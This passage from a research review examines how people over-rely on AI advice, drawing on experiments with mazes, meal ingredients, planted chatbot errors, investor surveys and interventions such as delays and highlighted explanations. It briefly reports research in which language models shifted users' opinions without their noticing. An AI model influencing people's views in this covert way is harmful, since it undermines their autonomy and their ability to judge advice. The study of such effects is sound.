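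Participants had little sense of when they had named the wrong source for an idea. For chatbot ideas that they had put in their own words, their confidence was less than one point higher when they were right than when they were wrong. At the end, they also overestimated, by about 12% on average, how many ideas they had attributed correctly.

The experiment probably made sources easier to confuse than they are in ordinary work. Participants produced 40 ideas in a session of about 75 minutes, switching between working alone and using the chatbot, and could not choose when to use it. The parent with the school committee may well remember that she was stuck and decided to ask a chatbot. But she also presented the chatbot's idea in her own words, which is what caused the most errors in this experiment.

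These errors would distort any later self-report of how often someone uses AI ideas, which can be too low or too high depending on whether the AI helped with the wording. Suppose half of a person's 100 ideas came from a chatbot. If she wrote up all 100 in her own words, then at the rates in the table she would attribute only about 23 to the chatbot. If the chatbot helped to write up all 100, she would attribute about 58 to it.

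This could also create a false link between reliance and task difficulty. If the students in Toker and Akgun's experiment did more of their own writing in the demanding assignments, they might remember relying on ChatGPT less for those assignments, even if they had taken just as many ideas from it.

People can adopt an idea knowingly and later forget where it came from. Everyone in the experiment knew about the chatbot while copying from it. Whether they adopted an idea knowingly depends on what they were aware of at the time, but a questionnaire a week later mostly measures what they can reconstruct. In a brainstorming experiment, it would be better to ask people straight after each idea which examples they had used.

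People may also forget that AI changed their opinions. Zindulka and colleagues cite research by Jakesch and colleagues in which language models influenced users' opinions, and suggest that such influence could change how people remember their own contributions. Someone whose view shifted while she was writing with an assistant might later believe she had always held her new view. In that case, asking her afterwards whether the assistant had changed her mind wouldn't reveal the change, so a researcher would need to record her opinion before she started writing or compare her with people who wrote alone.

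### What people say in surveys

Surveys usually ask about habits over weeks or months, which gives people even more opportunity to misremember. They can still show what people believe about checking. *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a survey of investors by the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. In the survey, 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information and 86% understood the need to check the sources it refers to. Yet 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based solely on what an AI tells them.

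If the same people answered both questions, at least 24% understood the need to check sources and also thought it fine to rely on AI alone. These views can be consistent, since someone can consider checking good practice without thinking it essential. But whether people agree that they should check sources is a poor guide to whether they do.

Some reliance in this survey rests on false beliefs about safeguards, not about accuracy. Of the investors, 32% wrongly thought they could get compensation through official schemes if AI advice went wrong, and 44% wrongly thought that AI-generated financial information is regulated. An investor who expects compensation has less reason to check the advice, so she might rely on AI heavily even if she knows roughly how often it is wrong.

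Other surveys measure how much people say AI matters to their decisions. HSBC's *AI makes investors bolder but human expertise rules at decision time* reports a survey of about 10,000 wealthy investors in ten markets. In the survey, 73% said they used AI in finance and investment, but only 12% called it the most influential factor in their last investment decision, and 62% named financial professionals and institutions as their main source of investment ideas. HSBC sells financial advice, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

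The 12% figure is also a poor measure of how much influence AI had. Suppose an investor's decision depends 40% on her bank's adviser, 35% on an AI and 25% on the news. She can truthfully say that the AI was not the most influential factor, even though it accounted for more than a third of her decision.

People also seem to misjudge how their own AI use compares with other people's. Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, reports that people heavily overestimate how much others rely on AI to communicate, compared with themselves. The gap could arise because people exaggerate others' use or play down their own. They may have good reason to play it down if they expect disapproval, and an anonymous survey doesn't fully remove that concern.

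Surveys also can't establish overreliance, even if respondents remember accurately and answer honestly, because nobody can report errors they failed to notice. Someone who rarely checks an AI's answers will rarely discover that one was wrong, and she may sincerely report that she trusts the AI because it has never given her a wrong answer. If a survey finds that people with more confidence in AI check it less, their confidence may have made them stop checking, or checking less may have kept them from finding errors that would have lowered their confidence. A questionnaire that asks about confidence and checking at the same time can't distinguish between these explanations.

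### What logs show about copying and checking

Records of what people do on screen don't depend on what they remember. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting of 77 participants from two universities. Participants did three tasks with a chatbot based on GPT-4, and the researchers had planted plausible errors in its answers.

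In the first task, participants ranked 15 items by how useful they would be for surviving on the moon or in a desert. In the second, they summarised a 700-word scientific article, and in the third they planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's errors included a wrong ranking of the survival items, 11 altered facts from the article and 20 false travel details, such as wrong admission prices. For the ranking task, the researchers measured overreliance by comparing each person's score with and without the chatbot. For the other two, they counted how many of the planted errors appeared in each person's answer.

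A computer program then divided the logs into segments of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar segments. The table shows some of the behaviour associated with high and low overreliance.

| Task | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking items | Went back to the chatbot's answer for each item | Read the answer, then ranked the items independently |
| Summarising | Scrolled roughly through the page and pasted long passages | Read the task carefully first and edited specific places |
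| Planning a trip | Copied and pasted five or six times a minute, without editing | Copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |

The link between pasting and errors is partly built into the measure, because someone who pastes whole paragraphs will carry over more planted errors than someone who writes a short summary, even if neither notices any. The time limits also encouraged copying, because the researchers set them so that participants would need the chatbot to finish. Pasting therefore goes with more errors in the final text, but the logs aren't evidence that people who paste a lot have stopped thinking.

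Some behaviour that looks like checking was associated with high overreliance. In the ranking task, a group of nine people paused for a long time and typed and deleted text before sending a prompt to the chatbot. According to Liu and colleagues, such users hesitated at first but eventually trusted the chatbot's answer. Follow-up questions could not have helped much, because the chatbot had instructions to defend its wrong ranking with convincing reasons. In an ordinary log, a long pause and several critical questions would probably look like careful use.

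After each task, participants described their strategies. One person with high overreliance wrote, "show the situation and the items to GPT, ask she to order them". This participant clearly knew that the chatbot had produced the ranking but apparently did not know that the ranking was wrong. People can therefore know how much they rely on an AI without knowing that they rely on it too much. However, the researchers used these descriptions to help interpret the logs, so the agreement between the two is not independent evidence that people generally describe their reliance accurately.

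### Records of everyday use

Liu and colleagues knew which answers were wrong because they had planted the errors. Records of everyday use rarely show which answers were wrong, but *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) partly overcomes this problem. It uses data from a US wealth management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. The data link investors' questions and the assistant's answers to the investors' later trades and holdings.

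Baldinger compared how portfolios changed as different investors adopted the assistant at different times. Adoption increased investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. It also reduced "return loss", the expected return that investors give up by holding too few different investments for the risk they take. The average reduction was 0.43 percentage points, and investors with the least diversified portfolios had the largest reduction, 1.01 points.

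Finance theory provides a standard for a well-diversified portfolio, so Baldinger could measure an improvement without judging every answer. By this standard, using the assistant seems to have been sensible on average. Some investors could still have followed bad advice, and the trades don't show whether people realised how much the assistant had influenced them. The record may also overstate that influence, because an investor who has just decided to move her money into index funds might open the assistant to ask how to do it.

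Most tasks have no comparable standard. If a user copies a chatbot's summary of a contract, the log shows that she accepted it but not whether it was accurate. It may also miss her checks, for example if she read the contract on paper or asked a colleague. Logs from AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, also don't reliably show how closely a user supervises the work. A user who approves each step may be clicking without reading, while a user who lets the agent run may be watching it closely or planning to test the finished work. If people approve fewer steps on complex tasks, they may be supervising the agent less or just differently.

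People also choose which tasks to bring to an AI, so it is hard to compare easy and hard tasks in a usage log. In the invented example below, a programmer has 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones in a month.

| | Easy jobs | Hard jobs |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 100 | 100 |
| Jobs she brings to the AI | 80 | 20 |
| AI answers she accepts unchecked | 40 | 16 |
| **Unchecked share of jobs brought to the AI** | **50%** | **80%** |
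| **Unchecked share of all jobs** | **40%** | **16%** |

The log would show her accepting a larger share of the AI's answers without checking on hard jobs than on easy ones. But over the whole month, she relied on unchecked answers for less than half as many hard jobs as easy ones. She may have brought the AI only the hard jobs she expected it to do well, in which case the 80% could be sensible. To find out, a researcher would need to know about the 80 hard jobs she kept for herself, which the AI company's log doesn't record.

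## Experiments that try to reduce overreliance

Researchers have tried to reduce overreliance by making AI answers easier to check and by interrupting people, for example by making them wait or decide for themselves first. Easier checking should help, especially on hard tasks, if people accept wrong answers because checking isn't worth the effort. Interruptions should help more if people accept wrong answers out of habit or inattention.

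### Mazes with answers that are easy or hard to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how hard it was to check an AI's suggestions in several maze experiments. Participants worked out which of four exits a maze led to. Easy mazes had 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot studies (83.5%).

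Some participants saw only the suggested exit, so they had to solve the maze to check it. Others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall, so they only had to follow the path to check the exit. A third group got the same path in words ("left, up, right"), which took much more effort to follow.

The table shows how much each change raised the odds of following wrong advice. The figures are converted from the paper's model estimates, assuming those estimates use the logarithmic scale usual for such models.

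| Change | Odds multiplied by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Medium mazes instead of easy ones, exit only | 53 | 13–240 |
| Exit only instead of highlighted path, easy mazes | 1.2 | 0.2–9 |
| Exit only instead of highlighted path, medium mazes | 2.5 | 0.7–8 |
| Exit only instead of highlighted path, hard mazes | 5.7 | 2.4–16 |
| Written instead of highlighted path, medium mazes | 5.1 | 1.7–16 |
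| Written instead of highlighted path, hard mazes | 5.1 | 2.0–13 |
| Bonus of 1 cent instead of 50 cents, hard mazes | 2.5 | 1.5–4.3 |

A factor of 5.7 means that someone who follows wrong advice half the time on hard mazes when she sees only the exit would follow it about 15% of the time when the path is highlighted.

The study in the first row is strong evidence that people follow wrong advice more when a task is harder. But for the easy mazes, the researchers kept only ones that all six of their testers had solved, so people had almost no reason to get those wrong. The AI was also just as accurate on the harder mazes, so it made sense for people to rely on it more there.

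Making answers easier to check clearly reduced overreliance, but the evidence that it helped most on hard tasks is less clear. The highlighted path had a clear effect only on hard mazes, yet the intervals for the three maze sizes overlap widely, and the paper reports no direct test of whether the effect grew with difficulty. Replacing the written path with the highlighted one helped equally on medium and hard mazes. That comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers recruited the participants who saw written paths later instead of assigning everyone at random.

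People did not seem to offset these gains by rejecting correct advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues don't report separately how often people followed correct advice, but overall accuracy on hard mazes rose when the path was highlighted. So any accuracy lost by rejecting correct advice must have been smaller than the accuracy gained by rejecting wrong advice.

In a small exploratory study, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed wrong advice. However, the colour showed them the mistake, and a real AI could do that only if it could detect the mistake itself.

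The effects of the bonus, and of rewards and feedback in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, fit the idea that people weigh effort against benefits. Vasconcelos and colleagues also measured how much people valued an explanation. Seventy-six participants chose repeatedly between doing a maze with only the suggested exit for 100 credits and doing it with the path as well for fewer credits. They gave up about 17 more credits for the path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people overrely strategically. The results show that people notice effort and will give up credits to avoid it, but someone might buy the path to save work and never use it to check the AI.

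### Why explanations had seemed useless

Earlier studies mostly found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, and some found that they increased it. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the explanations in those studies saved people too little effort. Bansal and colleagues, for example, gave people written arguments for answers to questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Following such an argument can take as much work as answering the question. In another study, people estimated the calories in a meal from a photograph, and the explanation listed the calories in each ingredient. To check the explanation, they had to estimate every ingredient instead of the whole meal.

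This is plausible, but it is easy to explain a failed experiment this way afterwards. Vasconcelos and colleagues themselves stopped two preregistered studies early because they saw no large effect. In both studies, people answered questions about Wikipedia text that was one paragraph long in the easy condition and five in the hard one, and highlighting marked the AI's answer. The researchers suspect that five paragraphs were too easy to skim, and many participants reported skimming or searching. To make the theory easier to refute, researchers would have to measure how long checking takes before they test whether an explanation helps.

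Experiments with language models have since given mixed results. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) again used LSAT questions. When people saw a language model's explanation as well as the AI's answer, they agreed with right answers more often (89.2% instead of 62.5%) and more often answered correctly when the AI was wrong (47.5% instead of 27.5%). Explanations by human experts helped less. These figures imply that the AI was right about 60% of the time, so people with the model's explanations, who got 72.5% right, did better than the AI alone. However, the test statistics suggest that the experiment had only 80 to 90 participants.

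In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers about documents, and some of the answers contained known errors. People who saw relevant passages from the document did about as well as those given the whole document, and worked faster. People who saw a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer were also fast, but they relied on the explanation too much and became less accurate. Long answers made this worse, which is some evidence that complexity increases overreliance. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a similar result by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations increased reliance while sources helped people reject wrong answers.

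Help probably reduces overreliance when it lets people see the mistake for themselves, such as a path that crosses a wall or a passage that contradicts an answer. If a language model merely tells them that a document supports a claim, they have another claim to check and an easy reason not to check the original one.

People can also rely on information about an AI's uncertainty instead of checking its answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking individual uncertain words made people agree with the AI more but didn't help them detect its errors. When the marks showed uncertain relations instead, people clicked fewer links and searched the web less. Similarly, in the prescribing experiment, the alerts seemed to direct students' checking away from drugs without an alert.

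### Deciding first, waiting or asking for the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested interruptions, which they call cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" are meant to make doctors think again. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour.

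A simulated AI recommended an ingredient replacement and was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. In the interrupted versions, participants saw the advice only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace. The last row is calculated from the others.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Interrupted |
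|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The interruptions reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people also used correct advice less. Their accuracy rose 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong and fell about 5 points on the rest, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Even with an interruption, they did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. For the complete decision, including the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant.

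No interruption worked significantly better than the others. When people had to click for the advice, some of the benefit may have come from those who never clicked, since they had no advice to follow. The experiment did not vary difficulty.

Inattention seems to explain the participants' mistakes better than a sensible decision to avoid the effort of checking. When the AI was wrong, it had missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. People could have compared the photograph with the on-screen list of ingredients the AI had recognised. On these questions, almost half of those without AI found the right ingredient, compared with only 8% of those shown the wrong advice straight away.

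But participants had little reason to make even a small effort, because they earned a fixed $2.50, with a $3 bonus only for the best performer in each batch. An interruption also changes how much effort checking takes, since someone who has already worked out her own answer can easily compare it with the AI's. The success of interruptions therefore doesn't rule out that people weigh effort against benefits.

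Buçinca and colleagues also compared people with high and low "need for cognition", meaning how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Interruptions reduced overreliance from 77% to 57% in the high group and from 50% to 37% in the low group, where the fall was not significant. The researchers conclude that interruptions help people who enjoy thinking more than those who don't. This is uncertain, because both groups improved by similar amounts (21 and 17 points) at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. More surprisingly, the high group followed wrong advice more often than the low group did without interruptions. People in the low group more often made mistakes of their own, so their lower rate of following wrong advice didn't mean that they had checked it.

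People rated the interrupted versions as more complex, but the average differences in trust (3.72 against 3.91 out of 5) and liking (3.62 against 3.78) were not significant. Only people with a high need for cognition trusted and liked the interrupted versions significantly less. These results only partly support the paper's claim that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Participants who liked or trusted the system less did better when the AI was wrong, but this doesn't prove that they disliked having to think, because people who notice an AI's mistakes have good reason to trust it less.

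Researchers have since tried similar interruptions in AI-assisted writing, for example in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

### Splitting the advice by type of evidence

In the used-car experiment described in the first section, Mishra and colleagues hoped that people would rely on the AI more appropriately if they could see its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, because a conflict between the two might warn them that the overall advice was wrong.

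| | Overall advice only | Separate assessments shown too |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| Rejected wrong advice when the assessments agreed | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Rejected wrong advice when they conflicted | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People followed correct advice more often but rejected wrong advice less often, the opposite of what happened with interruptions. Mishra and colleagues measured appropriate reliance as the share of final decisions that were correct. This share rose by 2.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.074). They did not vary how hard the cars were to judge.

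More reliance was still useful on average. Every group got 62% to 67% of decisions right, while the AI was right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by always following it. But the separate assessments told people more about the AI's conclusions without giving them new evidence about the car. Both assessments also came from the same model, GPT-5.1, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts would be.

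Everyone had to spend at least 20 seconds on each car, so a pause alone doesn't ensure that people examine advice critically. They could see the advice during the pause, unlike those who had to wait in the meal experiment.

### An AI that sometimes declines to answer

An AI could also reduce overreliance by giving no advice when it is likely to be wrong. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects people's response to the advice the AI does give. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. Each question had two good options. Participants chose one, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer.

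One AI gave advice every time. Participants read that the other would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it replied "No advice available" to two of the first six questions. On the last two questions, both AIs recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen. The table shows how often participants switched to it.

| Self-rated financial expertise | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
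|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect differed significantly between the two groups, although the fall among people with lower self-rated expertise was not significant by itself. Among the self-rated experts, the AI that sometimes declined seems to have prevented a drop in acceptance rather than caused a rise. When their first answer was poor, they accepted 57% of the constant adviser's recommendations early on and 41% later, compared with 61% and 67% for the AI that sometimes declined.

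Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that self-rated experts get tired of comparing each recommendation with their own judgment. Those with the AI that sometimes declined reported less mental effort, but this accounted for only an estimated 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference. The AI that always gave a recommendation may also have annoyed them. On two early questions, it recommended the other good option even to people who had already chosen well. The researchers found no sign that more disagreements led to lower acceptance, but only about half of the 115 self-rated experts had this AI.

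The experiment can't show whether declining to answer reduces overreliance, or whether people who rejected more wrong advice would also reject more right advice, because all the advice was right. If anything, the change among self-rated experts reduced underreliance. The AI declined at random, and the researchers did not vary difficulty. A real system would probably decline more often on hard questions, which would protect people from wrong answers but leave them without help where they may need it most.

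The result also suggests that people who are confident in their own answer can save effort by ignoring the AI's advice. Accepting it may be easiest for those who doubt their answer.

### Showing writers how much they have borrowed

Welzel and Vincent propose a different remedy for overreliance in writing. They built a text editor into which people paste any AI output they consult. As they write, bars at the side show how similar their draft is to that output. The aim is to make people aware of how much they borrow rather than to stop them.

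So far, the researchers have tested the editor only with four university students, who thought aloud while writing three paragraphs on a topic of their choice. The bars influenced how these students wrote. One tried to make the bars go down, while another concluded, "I could rely more on it from what I'm seeing on the panel". But the study had no comparison group or deliberately wrong suggestions, and it did not vary task difficulty. It can't show whether the students relied on AI more appropriately, or whether the editor helps people reject bad suggestions or makes them reject good ones.

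The bars also measure similarity rather than quality, so a student can lower them by rewording a bad AI idea or raise them by keeping a good one. A better test would plant errors in the AI output, give some writers the editor with bars and others the same editor without them, and count how many errors each group kept.

### How deliberate is the reliance?

The maze experiments show that people's reliance depends on effort and money. In the bonus experiment, each participant did some mazes for 1 cent and others for 50 cents, and participants followed wrong advice less often when the bonus was higher. Their reliance was not a fixed habit, since it changed within a single session. However, the meal experiment suggests that people can miss mistakes they could have noticed with little effort.

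Vasconcelos and colleagues call reliance a strategic choice, but people can respond to incentives without making a conscious decision. A larger bonus may make people more attentive without making them consider whether to trust the AI. After the mazes, the researchers asked participants to choose a description of how they had used the AI, from not using it to always taking its suggestion. Answers that matched participants' behavior would suggest that they at least knew how much they were relying on the AI, but the researchers don't report comparing the two.

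An experiment could better distinguish between the explanations by combining the two remedies. Some people would see the highlighted path immediately and others only after a wait, on both easy and hard mazes. If people don't check because of the effort, the path should help on hard mazes even without a wait. If they don't check because they aren't paying attention, the path should help much more when they have to wait for it.
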